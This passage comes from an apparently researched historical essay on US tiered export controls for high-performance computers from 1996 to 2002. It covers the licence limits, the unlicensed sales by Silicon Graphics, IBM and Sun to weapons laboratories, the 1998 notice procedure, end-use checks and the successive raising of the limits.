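Tier 3 put Russia and China, two nuclear powers that CoCom had treated as adversaries, together with Israel, a close American partner, and with India and Pakistan, which were rivals of each other. It also included the three Baltic states, Andorra and Vanuatu. Somalia and Liberia were in Tier 2, although the United Nations had embargoed arms sales to both. On paper, a buyer in Mogadishu could import a 10,000-MTOPS machine without a licence, while a bank in Estonia needed one. Probably nobody in Somalia wanted such a machine, so the placement did little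 harm, but it suggests that officials did not look closely at countries without a market. Laos appears in the lists for both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The limits had little commercial effect in most Tier 3 countries. GAO counted 220 high-performance computers exported to the tier from January 1996 to September 1997. China bought 77, Israel 48, Russia 28, India 19 and Saudi Arabia 13, while the other 45 countries together bought 35. Officials could distinguish between buyers in the tier only when a sale needed a licence. Eighteen of Israel's machines needed one, and none of China's or India's did.

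Hong Kong was also in a different tier from the rest of China. It was in Tier 2 and stayed there after Britain returned it to China in July 1997. A company in Hong Kong could import a machine of 9,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a company across the border in Shenzhen needed a licence for anything above 7,000. GAO advised monitoring whether Hong Kong's export controls stayed independent, and noted that Hong Kong and China together had bought more American machines than Italy. Officials later moved several countries to less restricted tiers.

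### A sale to India, step by step

In the rule, the Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation for a civilian buyer in India. The seller had to follow roughly these steps.

1. Rate the machine. At 5,000 MTOPS it was too fast for the ordinary general licence, which stopped at 2,000, so the seller needed the new exception. The workstation also had a graphics accelerator that could draw 10 million vectors per second. The exception disregarded most technical features other than CTP, but it excluded accelerators above 10 million, so this one only just qualified.
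2. Look up the country. India was in Tier 3, where the exception covered civilian sales up to 7,000 MTOPS.
3. Establish who the buyer was and what the machine was for. If the seller knew of a military or weapons-related user or use, it had to apply for a licence.
4. Restrict what happened next. The buyer could not re-export the machine or pass it to a military user without permission. Nationals of the seven Tier 4 countries could not use it, whether in person or over a network. (Banks, insurers and similar businesses only had to keep such people from programming it.)
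5. Keep a record of the shipment date, the end user, any dealers in between, the rating, the number of machines, their value and their use.

If the workstation had rated 1,900 MTOPS, the seller could normally have shipped it even to a military buyer. At 8,000 MTOPS, the seller would have needed a licence for any buyer, though officials would generally have approved a civilian sale. The need for a licence depended on step 3 only between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and about 92 percent of the high-performance computers that American companies exported in this period were in that range.

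Step 3 was also the hardest to carry out. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell military from civilian buyers in some Tier 3 countries, particularly China. A university might forecast the weather and also do aerodynamics for a missile programme. The rule directed officials to consider such mixed uses when they reviewed an application, but the seller first had to decide whether to apply. The White House fact sheet issued with Clinton's announcement, *Export Controls on Computers*, promised regulations to clarify when exporters had to investigate suspicious circumstances, and advised them to contact the Commerce Department if they had doubts about a buyer.

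Upgrades caused a similar difficulty. The exception did not cover parts that the seller knew would take a machine over the limit. If the Indian buyer later ordered extra processors to reach 8,000 MTOPS, the original seller would have to refuse or apply for a licence. But if the buyer bought them from a second-hand dealer, the original seller would probably never find out.

### Limits meant to last two years

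The rule set the civilian limit for Tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS and the limit for Tier 2 at 10,000, figures that match two judgments in the rule. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available on open international markets within two years, and they had found a significant number of strategic applications at 10,000 MTOPS and above.

The administration wanted a policy that would remain effective for 18 to 24 months, so it set the Tier 3 limit for the market it expected in 1997. The White House called the forecast conservative. But Goodman and colleagues estimated that in 1996 controls could be effective only above about 4,800 MTOPS. For the first year or so, civilian buyers in China and Russia could therefore get machines of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS that the United States might still have controlled. This probably did little harm, since the same study found few military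 applications in that range.

The limit was also likely to become outdated before the two years were up, because the study's projection for 1997 already exceeded it. The study had called for yearly reviews, but the limits were fixed figures that only a new rule could change, and the government was slow to write one. In September 1998, almost 32 months after the tiers took effect, William Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the administration was moving into a new review.

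The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in Tier 3 has no such documented explanation. When GAO asked for the minutes of the interagency meetings, it learned that there were none. Senator Cochran suspected pressure from the computer industry. Harold Johnson of GAO doubted this because he would have expected industry to get a higher limit, though he said he was speculating. The number may have been left over from the unsuccessful 1993 proposal.

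The limit of 2,000 MTOPS is also hard to reconcile with the forecast that machines of 6,000 MTOPS would soon be on sale everywhere. If the forecast was right, a Chinese weapons laboratory could get one even if American companies refused to supply it, and would at most lose the maker's installation and support. If American companies could reliably keep such machines from weapons laboratories, the machines were easier to control than the administration supposed, and the administration had less reason to free them for civilian buyers.

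### Fewer licences and more work for sellers

Licensing shrank quickly. The figures for computers, by fiscal year, are GAO's:

| | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 459 | 125 |
| Approved | 395 | 42 |
| Denied | 1 | 6 |
| Withdrawn without action | 63 | 77 |

American companies exported 3,330 high-performance computers in fiscal 1997, about four times as many as the year before, and about 96 percent of exports in the rule's first two years needed no individual licence. GAO cautioned that the rule may not account for all of this change. More and more ordinary machines were passing 2,000 MTOPS, so the count would have risen under any policy.

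The government no longer reviewed most sales in advance. It relied on sellers to screen buyers, keep records and report them every quarter. One of the administration's stated goals for the rule was to track sales worldwide and learn how other countries used fast computers for military purposes, but the records were poorly suited to this. One company named a single dealer although it used several. Another supplied statements from its dealers rather than from the final users, and listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". Better records were evidently possible, since a third company required its dealers by contract to identify the final user.

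### Arguments over tiering

Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls*, argued that lifting controls where they did no good would let the government concentrate on the sales that mattered. When he took office, he said, almost any computer more powerful than a basic desktop needed a licence, even though shops from Hong Kong to Frankfurt sold many such machines.

The licence figures give this argument some support. In 1995 officials denied one of 459 applications, so for most exporters licensing meant delay and paperwork before approval. In 1997 they denied six of 125, which suggests that a larger share of the remaining cases deserved a close look. But denials understate what licensing achieved, because officials could also attach conditions to approvals, and some companies withdrew applications that might have been denied.

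Clinton also said that the old rules had restricted American companies while foreign competitors won major contracts. This claim is weaker, because a Commerce Department study from the same year, cited by GAO, found that American manufacturers dominated the world market.

Reinsch gave a military reason for the reform. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the President had chosen the Defense Department's proposal over those of other agencies. As he understood the department's reasoning, the armed forces increasingly depended on fast computers but accounted for less than a tenth of the manufacturers' business, and exports paid for research that benefited the Pentagon. This is a good reason to avoid needless controls in general, but only 5.5 percent of the machines exported under the new rule went to Tier 3. Stricter limits there would have cost the industry little at the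 time, though Reinsch feared they would open the market to new competitors from South Korea, Taiwan and Europe.

From the start, critics expected the change to worsen the spread of weapons, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Export Rules to Ease On Some Supercomputers* (1995). At the 1998 hearing, Senator Fred Thompson said he was amazed that companies had shipped machines of 2,000 to 5,000 MTOPS to China and India without licences, given the Energy Department's finding that such computers could help their nuclear programmes. Reinsch replied that people could design nuclear weapons even on a personal computer. He also acknowledged that the administration had considered which computers it could control before it considered national security.

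That order of questions weakens the claim that tiering matched controls to risk. Officials ranked countries by risk, but they based the civilian limit for Tier 3 on a forecast of the computer market. They had not worked out what China, India or Russia could each do with a 7,000 MTOPS machine, so they could not know whether one limit suited all three.

In *Supercomputer Export Controls*, Gary Milhollin (1997), then director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, attacked the reliance on sellers. He told a House committee that an exporter had to learn enough about a buyer to be sure the exception applied, and that asking too few questions was no excuse. He wanted the government to see the buyer's name before each Tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS. Companies had sold only 91 such machines from early 1996 to the spring of 1997, which he calculated as about two a week. Even in fiscal 1997,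 when GAO counted 171, officials would have had only three or four buyers a week to check.

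## Unlicensed sales to weapons laboratories and the response of Congress, 1996 to 1998

Milhollin could cite recent examples. In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told reporters that his ministry had bought American supercomputers, although the Clinton administration had recently turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell to the ministry's weapons laboratories. (Johnston dates the announcement to February, but the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* gives January.) By the end of 1997, three unlicensed sales to military buyers were public and Congress had reversed part of the 1996 reform.

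### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

In 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four Challenge L computers to the All-Russian Institute for Technical Physics in Snezhinsk, and sent upgrades in early January 1997. The institute, better known as Chelyabinsk-70, is one of Russia's two main laboratories for designing nuclear warheads. Johnston quotes press reports that put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. A machine of that speed needed a licence if the Russian buyer was a weapons laboratory, but not if the buyer was civilian.

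The institute said that it would model radioactive pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics (1997) said in a statement that it had believed it needed no licence for these uses. Its head, Edward McCracken, took responsibility for "not asking the right questions". The company could easily have found the answers, because in 1995 the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites for American exporters. The guide listed nuclear weapons development as Chelyabinsk's product line and included no civilian products. The exception did not cover this kind of buyer, even if the institute had described its plans truthfully.

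The case took six years to settle. In January 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a collection of enforcement cases. It also paid $182,000 in civil penalties, partly for illegal exports to Israel and for failing to file reports on sales to China and two Gulf states. The bureau suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia. Its summary does not mention any return of the computers.

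### IBM and Arzamas-16

IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, knew who its customer was. The Justice Department set out the sequence of events in a press release reprinted in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998):

- **Early 1995:** The subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov. A Russian company called Jet InfoSystems acted as the laboratory's agent.
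- **February 1996:** IBM applied for an American licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. It planned to ship from Germany and so needed a German licence too, which the German government refused in May.
- **May 1996:** The subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. It arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government site.
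- **September and October 1996:** The subsidiary sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, and trucks took them from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in early October. In the middle of that month, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the February application for the time being.
- **November 1996:** An IBM employee helped to install the 16 machines. Ofort ordered one more, for about $600,000, which left the Netherlands in February 1997.

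Some accounts give 16 computers and others 17 because GAO counted the later machine, while McLoughlin and Fergusson mention only the first shipment.

The subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the computers were for oil field research, according to court papers quoted by Miller (1998) in The Washington Post. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. The court fined it $8.5 million and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000, both the maximum. Together the penalties came to about four times the value of the goods. The department also imposed a two-year export ban, which it suspended on condition that the subsidiary had no dealings with nuclear or military buyers.

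The United States first insisted that Russia return the computers, and Russia refused. Russian officials said that American negotiators had promised access to supercomputers if Russia signed the nuclear test ban treaty, but the Clinton administration denied making such a promise. After two years of talks the two governments compromised. On 30 September 1999 the US energy secretary, Bill Richardson, announced that the 16 machines had been moved from the weapons laboratories to a civilian "open computing center" (Arms Control Today, *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*). The centre was also in Sarov, so the value of the compromise depended on whether the weapons designers could still use the computers there. Neither Arms Control Today nor McLoughlin and Fergusson mention the seventeenth computer in describing the agreement.

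### The Sun server in Changsha

In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported an E5000 server of about 2,700 MTOPS. Sun's shipping agent declared that it was going to a reseller's warehouse in Hong Kong, which was in Tier 2, so a machine of this speed needed no licence there. The Bureau of Industry and Security later charged that the server was actually bound for the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in China, which McLoughlin and Fergusson describe as a weapons research facility of the Chinese army.

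William Reinsch said that the Hong Kong firm had resold the server to a scientific institute near Beijing. American officials did not establish that the server was in Changsha until June 1997, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*. The bureau charged that a Sun employee then altered a letter about the sale after investigators had demanded it, changing the stated use from "Education Only" to "Electricity City".

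The server went back to the United States in November 1997. Sun and two subsidiaries settled in December 2003 for $291,000, and the Hong Kong reseller for $22,000. The settlement also covered the sale of two servers to the Egyptian army and several breaches of licence conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). The maximum civil penalty at the time was $11,000 per violation, which was unlikely to worry a company of Sun's size.

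### How far the civilian exemption was to blame

The exemption for civilian buyers best explains the sale to Chelyabinsk-70. It left sellers to screen their own customers, though a seller that checked carefully risked losing the order. Milhollin told Congress that the government would probably never have known about the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted to the press.

The IBM case mainly involved deliberate evasion. Arms Control Today gives an estimate of 10,000 MTOPS for the 16 computers. If that figure covers the whole network, each machine rated well under 1,000, far below even the limit for military buyers. The civilian exemption would then have had little to do with the sale, which was still a crime because the subsidiary had reason to believe the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work. The server in the Changsha case passed through Hong Kong, which was still under British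 rule and had a higher limit than China.

Other sales were harder to judge. Silicon Graphics sold a computer of about 6,000 MTOPS to a Chinese buyer that the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* linked to missile work. The company said it was "very comfortable" with the sale and that no licence was necessary. One of Silicon Graphics' customers was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large research organisation. The Academy's computers sat behind electronic firewalls, and Johnston observes that outsiders could hardly tell which of them did military work.

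In April 1997 Reinsch testified that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. By June the press was reporting hundreds, based on the theory that buyers were importing machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and adding processors to them. No agency had evidence of such upgrades, so the higher figure is unconfirmed.

### The 1998 Act

The House National Security Committee had been unhappy with the 1996 tiers from the start. Its Republican chairman, Floyd Spence, and its senior Democrat, Ronald Dellums, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would make the government screen buyers again. Computer companies objected. Samuel Berger, the President's national security adviser, called the amendment an unacceptable limit on presidential authority and threatened a veto, though the White House later withdrew the threat. The Senate also resisted at first.

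The New York Times disclosed the IBM sale on 27 October 1997, as noted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). Three weeks later, on 18 November, President Clinton signed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 with the computer provisions in it. They had four main parts:

1. **Notice.** An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country without a licence. The department passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
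2. **Objection.** If any of the five objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise it could ship.
3. **Verification.** The Commerce Department had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to Tier 3 after the Act became law, whether or not it had needed a licence. The Act set no deadline for these visits.
4. **Delay.** The President could raise the notice level, but only 180 days after reporting the reasons to Congress, a wait that later kept outdated levels in force. Removing a country from Tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

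The Act left the January 1996 limits in place and changed only the treatment of sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to buyers the seller believed were civilian.

The Act's notice requirement would very probably have stopped the sale to Chelyabinsk-70, because at least one of the agencies would have recognised the name. It would have done less in the other two cases. Sun's agent had declared a Tier 2 destination, for which the Act required no notice. IBM's subsidiary had sold through a middleman, and if each of the first 16 machines rated below 2,000 MTOPS, they would not have required notice either.

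### Thirteen months of notices

The notice procedure began on 3 February 1998. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* had expected about two notices a week, based on sales figures that Reinsch had given in April 1997. By 19 March 1999 officials had received 938, or about 16 a week. GAO reviewed them all:

| Country | Notices | Objections | Licence approved | Licence denied | Application returned |
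|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Others | 207 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

Of the 938 proposed exports, 828 went ahead without a licence and nine notices were incomplete. The other 101 drew objections, which meant the exporter could not ship without a licence. Six applications were denied, and the Commerce Department returned 79 without a decision, usually because the exporter had withdrawn or had not supplied missing information within 30 days. The objections therefore held up 85 sales, about 9 percent of the total. Some customers still got a computer because the exporter replaced the order with machines below 2,000 MTOPS. The department had no system for tracking resubmitted applications, although a licensing officer told GAO that there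 were very few.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales and the Defense Department to 55, with some overlap. The State Department objected to 14 and the Commerce Department to three. The Energy Department, which ran the American nuclear weapons laboratories, objected to none. It may still have seen risks, since agencies often stayed silent if another had already objected.

The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because it believed that they had close ties to the army and that the computers could help the army command its forces. The State Department also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, but the Commerce Department thought this went beyond the purpose of the procedure. Most of the objections to sales to India followed from the sanctions that the United States imposed after the nuclear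 tests of May 1998.

GAO considered the procedure a success, partly because it had flagged nine buyers who had earlier received computers without a licence. The Commerce Department replied that these cases amounted to only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Four of the nine cases give GAO's argument little support, because the buyers were in India and the objections to them rested on sanctions that did not exist when they bought their first machines. That leaves five cases in which a seller may have misjudged a customer. The true number of past mistakes is probably higher, because the agencies could only check buyers who came back for another machine.

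The procedure also delayed exporters. *High Performance Computers*, a Commerce Department account of the controls in 1998, reported that most waited only ten days, but that a licence for Tier 3 routinely took more than 90. In the same account, the department acknowledged a "decreasing probability" that the controls would achieve their aim. That year, 31 of the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement supported removing controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, twice the level at which American exporters had to give notice.

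### Checking where the computers were

In January 1998 the Commerce Department drafted rules under which foreign buyers would report on their own use of a computer. Milhollin said this treated supercomputers like blenders, for which a customer fills out a little card and sends it in. Computer companies also disliked the draft, because it imposed unenforceable duties on foreign firms.

In practice, American officials made the visits. Embassy staff made some of them, and the Bureau of Export Administration sent teams of two agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time. They recorded the machine's serial number and location and asked who could reach it over a network. They also looked for signs of military use, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial building.

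Such a visit could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but could show little about how it was used. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily hide a machine's use. A proper check would have required sending experts to examine the machine's internal records, which was expensive and intrusive.

GAO's figures for the first year under the Act, to 17 November 1998, are as follows:

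| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Others | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

The Act led to more inspections. Embassy staff had made only 20 checks on computers in the previous three calendar years, and special teams had made 19 visits in 1997. Outside China, officials checked about half of the new machines within the year.

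China had never allowed such checks, which it regarded as a matter of sovereignty. In June 1998 its trade ministry agreed to permit them under certain conditions, but the agreement was not legally binding and did not apply to the 105 computers that had arrived since the Act became law. Another 82 arrived later without an end-user certificate, a Chinese government document that the agreement required. The Commerce Department was partly responsible for the missing certificates, because it did not require American exporters to obtain them until February 1999.

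The department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, which it did not count as complete, found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military buyer. These were probably the two servers, each rated at 2,475 MTOPS, that Sun's Egyptian distributor passed to the Egyptian army. If so, this check uncovered a diversion that the seller had not reported, and is the best evidence that the checks were worthwhile.

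The department nevertheless complained that the visits took agents away from investigations, and that rising performance and falling prices would soon make it impossible to check every machine. It could not name an investigation that had suffered or show when checking every machine would become impossible. Its general argument was still sound, because a fixed level of 2,000 MTOPS was bound to cover more computers each year.

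### The Cox committee

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had passed technology to China. Its mandate extended to computers. The public version of its report appeared on 25 May 1999. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise the findings on computers:

- Chinese buyers had got around American export policy, and American officials had not monitored or enforced it properly.
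- American companies generally did not know what their Chinese customers used the computers for.
- Exports to China had grown, and buyers there were linking slower machines to get more computing power.
- The line between private and state-owned Chinese companies was unclear, and some computers had ended up in military use.
- Chinese students with access to fast computers at American universities and federal laboratories might be working for Chinese intelligence.
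- China's resistance had prevented the United States from verifying where the computers were and how buyers used them.

GAO's figures strongly support the last finding, since officials had checked one of 191 computers. The Changsha case supports the first. The growth in exports is much weaker evidence of a military danger, because China was a fast-growing market and the agencies objected to only 12 percent of proposed sales there, even though they knew the buyers' names.

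The committee recommended an annual intelligence assessment of computer exports to China and tests of how well exported machines would work when linked together. It wanted the United States to press other manufacturing countries to adopt similar controls. If China refused transparent inspections, the committee wanted the government to lower the performance limits for exports to China and deny some licences.

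The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should be commercial and that American officials needed to see how buyers used licensed machines. But it said that no country, including China, would accept inspections without notice. It also thought that visiting every computer was wasteful, regardless of the owner's business or how often inspectors had already been there. The first year's results partly support this objection, because the one diversion that inspectors found had gone through a distributor. Officials who chose their visits by risk might have found it with far fewer than 104 checks.

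McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 1998 Act as partly a response to the Cox report, which cannot be right, because Clinton signed the Act in November 1997, before the Cox committee existed. Arms Control Today's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) attributed the Act to reports that Russian and Chinese military laboratories had obtained American machines. The legislation of October 1999 more likely reflects the committee's work. In it, Congress told the President to seek a more open inspection agreement with China and allowed the verification level to rise with the notice level, so officials would no longer have to visit every machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

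This did not clear the backlog. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant commerce secretary for export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding. Some concerned computers that were no longer fast enough to be subject to export controls, but Garcia said China had also denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the Act.

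## Raising the thresholds to keep up with ordinary computers, 1999 to 2002

On 1 July 1999 President Clinton announced the first increase in the limits of January 1996. Officials had designed those limits to last two years, but they stayed in force for three and a half. The administration also promised to review the limits every six months. By March 2002 the government had raised them five times, and the fastest computer a civilian buyer in China could import without a licence was 27 times as fast as in 1996.

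The limits and dates below come from the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules, because later accounts conflict. The technology website TechJunkie, for example, dates the 28,000 MTOPS limit to July 1999, a year too early. The last column comes mainly from GAO. All figures are in MTOPS.

| Announced | In force | Tier 2 limit | Tier 3 limit | Level for advance notice, Tier 3 | Machine behind the limits |
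|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | 10,000 | Civilian 7,000; military 2,000 | 2,000 from February 1998 | Machines of up to 7,000 expected within two years |
| 1 July 1999 | 3 August 1999 | 20,000 | Civilian 12,300; military 6,500 from 23 January 2000 | 6,500 from 23 January 2000 | Servers with four and eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors, expected by July 2000 |
| 1 February 2000 | 10 March 2000 | 33,000 | Civilian 20,000; military 12,500 from 14 August 2000 | 12,500 from 14 August 2000 | No model named; processors expected within six months |
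| 3 August 2000 | 13 October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 28,000 from 26 February 2001 | Eight-processor computer of 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | None (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 from 20 March 2001 | No model named; officials cited linked personal computers |
| 2 January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 from 3 March 2002 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, expected in early 2002 |

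The last rule, in the Federal Register (2002), appeared on 8 March, five days after the increase it announced took effect. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) corrected it on 25 March because one paragraph still required a licence above 85,000 MTOPS.

### How officials chose the numbers

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable because they were so widely available. The rule names no machine, but Defense and Commerce officials told GAO that they had based the higher, civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS on an eight-processor computer with Intel chips. Two servers not yet on sale were to use Intel's forthcoming 750 MHz Pentium III Xeon processors. The manufacturer estimated that the four-processor server would rate 6,250 MTOPS and the eight-processor server 12,251 MTOPS, just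 49 below the civilian limit.

These two sizes of machine also explain why Tier 3 still had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) later wrote that the limits differed because officials judged computers with four processors easier to obtain, upgrade or assemble than computers with eight. Officials therefore let military buyers have the machines they thought those buyers could get anyway. This reason was clearer than any documented for the 1996 military limit of 2,000.

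In July 1999, officials predicted that the next review would set the Tier 2 limit between 32,000 and 36,000, and in February 2000 it was set at 33,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) does not say which machine this or the other February 2000 figures were based on, but GAO found that officials had again relied on what the industry expected to produce within six months.

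The August 2000 figures are easier to trace. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor by the autumn, which would bring a four-processor computer to about 24,000. It also expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 early the next year. Officials set the limit at 28,000.

Five months later they tripled the limit to 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) justifies the increase by the wide availability of computers, including personal computers that buyers could link together, without citing any single product.

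### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. The Motorola processor in the 400 MHz version was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 at which the 1998 Act required exporters to notify the government of sales to Tier 3. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*, Apple's head, Steve Jobs, announced that the US government classified the machine as a supercomputer and that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide".

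An Apple television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the Power Mac G4. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the narrator said that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time in history, and that PCs with Pentium chips were "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still repeats that the Pentagon banned sales in 50 countries.

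The G4 was not banned in most of those countries. Under the rule in force since 3 August, Apple could sell it to a civilian buyer anywhere in Tier 3 if it notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected within ten days. Apple needed a licence to sell to a military buyer there. It could not sell the G4 in the Tier 4 countries, but the embargo there also covered practically every other personal computer.

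The G4 was not unusual. In GAO's list of processors on sale in October 1999, a single 700 MHz Athlon from Advanced Micro Devices was rated at 2,130 MTOPS. Two 733 MHz Pentium III processors in one machine were rated at 3,177, well above the G4. Some Pentium computers were therefore subject to the same rule.

The notice requirement for the G4 lasted 145 days, until both the notice level and the military limit rose to 6,500 on 23 January 2000. The President had announced this change two months before Apple released the computer, but the 1998 Act required him to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress. The G4, a desktop computer, had overtaken the level set by Congress 21 months after it became law.

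### How fast the limits rose

From January 1996 to March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in 74 months:

190,000 / 7,000 ≈ 27.1

log₂ 27.1 ≈ 4.76 doublings

74 / 4.76 ≈ 15.5 months per doubling

The limit for military buyers in Tier 3 rose even more, increasing 95-fold from 2,000 to 190,000. It was still 2,000 on 22 January 2000 but had reached 85,000 by 19 January 2001.

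The civilian limit doubled every 15.5 months on average, but it did not change at all for the first 43 months. It rose to 12,300 in August 1999 and doubled about every eight months from then on.

Faster chips account for only part of the rise in the thresholds. In July 1999 officials based the threshold on an eight-processor server rated at 12,251 MTOPS, or about 1,530 per processor. In January 2002 they based it on a 32-processor server rated at roughly 190,000, or about 5,940 per processor. The rating per processor had risen 3.9-fold, and the number of processors in what officials treated as an ordinary computer had risen fourfold. An eight-processor server with Itanium chips, reportedly rated at 6,500 MTOPS each, would have justified a limit of 52,000 at most. About half of the doublings after August 1999 therefore came from a change in what officials considered ordinary, a judgment that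 is much easier to dispute than the speed of a chip.

### What a 180-day wait cost

The President could raise the licence limit for Tier 3 at once, but an increase in the level at which exporters had to give advance notice took effect only 180 days after he reported it. If ordinary computers double in performance every 15.5 months, they become about 30 percent faster in 180 days (2^(5.9/15.5) ≈ 1.3). A notice level that matched ordinary computers on the day of the report would therefore take effect when they were already 30 percent faster than that level.

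The revision of August 2000 shows this. On 3 August President Clinton announced that the licence limit and the notice level would both be 28,000 MTOPS. The licence limit was supposed to change immediately, but the Commerce Department did not publish the rule until 13 October. The 180 days for the notice level began only when Clinton reported to Congress on 30 August, so it stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001, 207 days after the announcement. At the average pace, the equivalent of a 28,000 MTOPS computer in August would have rated about 38,000 by that February.

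In the meantime, a company selling a four-processor computer of 24,000 MTOPS to a bank in Russia still had to notify the government, even though officials had described such machines as too widely available to control. The company needed a licence only if an agency objected.

The two levels had the same number but took effect on different dates, which confused even the Commerce Department. In its comments on a draft GAO report that autumn, the department treated 28,000 as the future notice level, and GAO pointed out that the President had also made it the licence limit, effective immediately.

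Every notice level that went through the 180-day wait was out of date by the administration's own standards either on arrival or within days:

| Notice level (MTOPS) | Took effect | President announced a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 23 January 2000 | 9 days later |
| 12,500 | 14 August 2000 | 11 days earlier |
| 28,000 | 26 February 2001 | 47 days earlier |

The last of these applied for only 22 days. By January 2001 the wait had fallen to 60 days, which at the same pace means a loss of about 9 percent.

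The half-year wait before the threshold rose usually delayed each sale by ten days, but it also let the agencies keep seeing buyers' names during that time. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3, with an average rating of 3,568 MTOPS. The agencies therefore probably stopped seeing most of this trade when the threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000.

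On 20 March 2001 the notice level rose to 85,000 MTOPS, the same as the licence limit. Any computer fast enough to require notice now needed a licence anyway, so the notices stopped. Congress had introduced them after the sale to Chelyabinsk-70, and they had lasted just over three years. For machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS, only the seller now checked the buyer, as before the notices began.

### What happened to the tiers

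Raising the limits was one way to relax the rules. The government also moved countries between tiers:

| Date | Country | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 1999 | Brazil, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| 15 June 2000 | Romania | Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
| 13 October 2000 | Argentina | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| 28 December 2000 | Estonia | Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
| 19 January 2001 | All remaining Tier 2 countries | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
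| 19 May 2001 | Lithuania | Tier 3 to Tier 1 |
| 2 May 2002 | Latvia | Tier 3 to Tier 1 |

None of the five revisions moved a country to a more restricted tier. Moves out of Tier 3 took longer because Congress had required 120 days' notice for them. The rule moving Estonia from Tier 3 to Tier 2 gave two different dates, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) confirmed in a correction that 28 December was the right one. Estonia spent 22 days in Tier 2 before the tier was eliminated.

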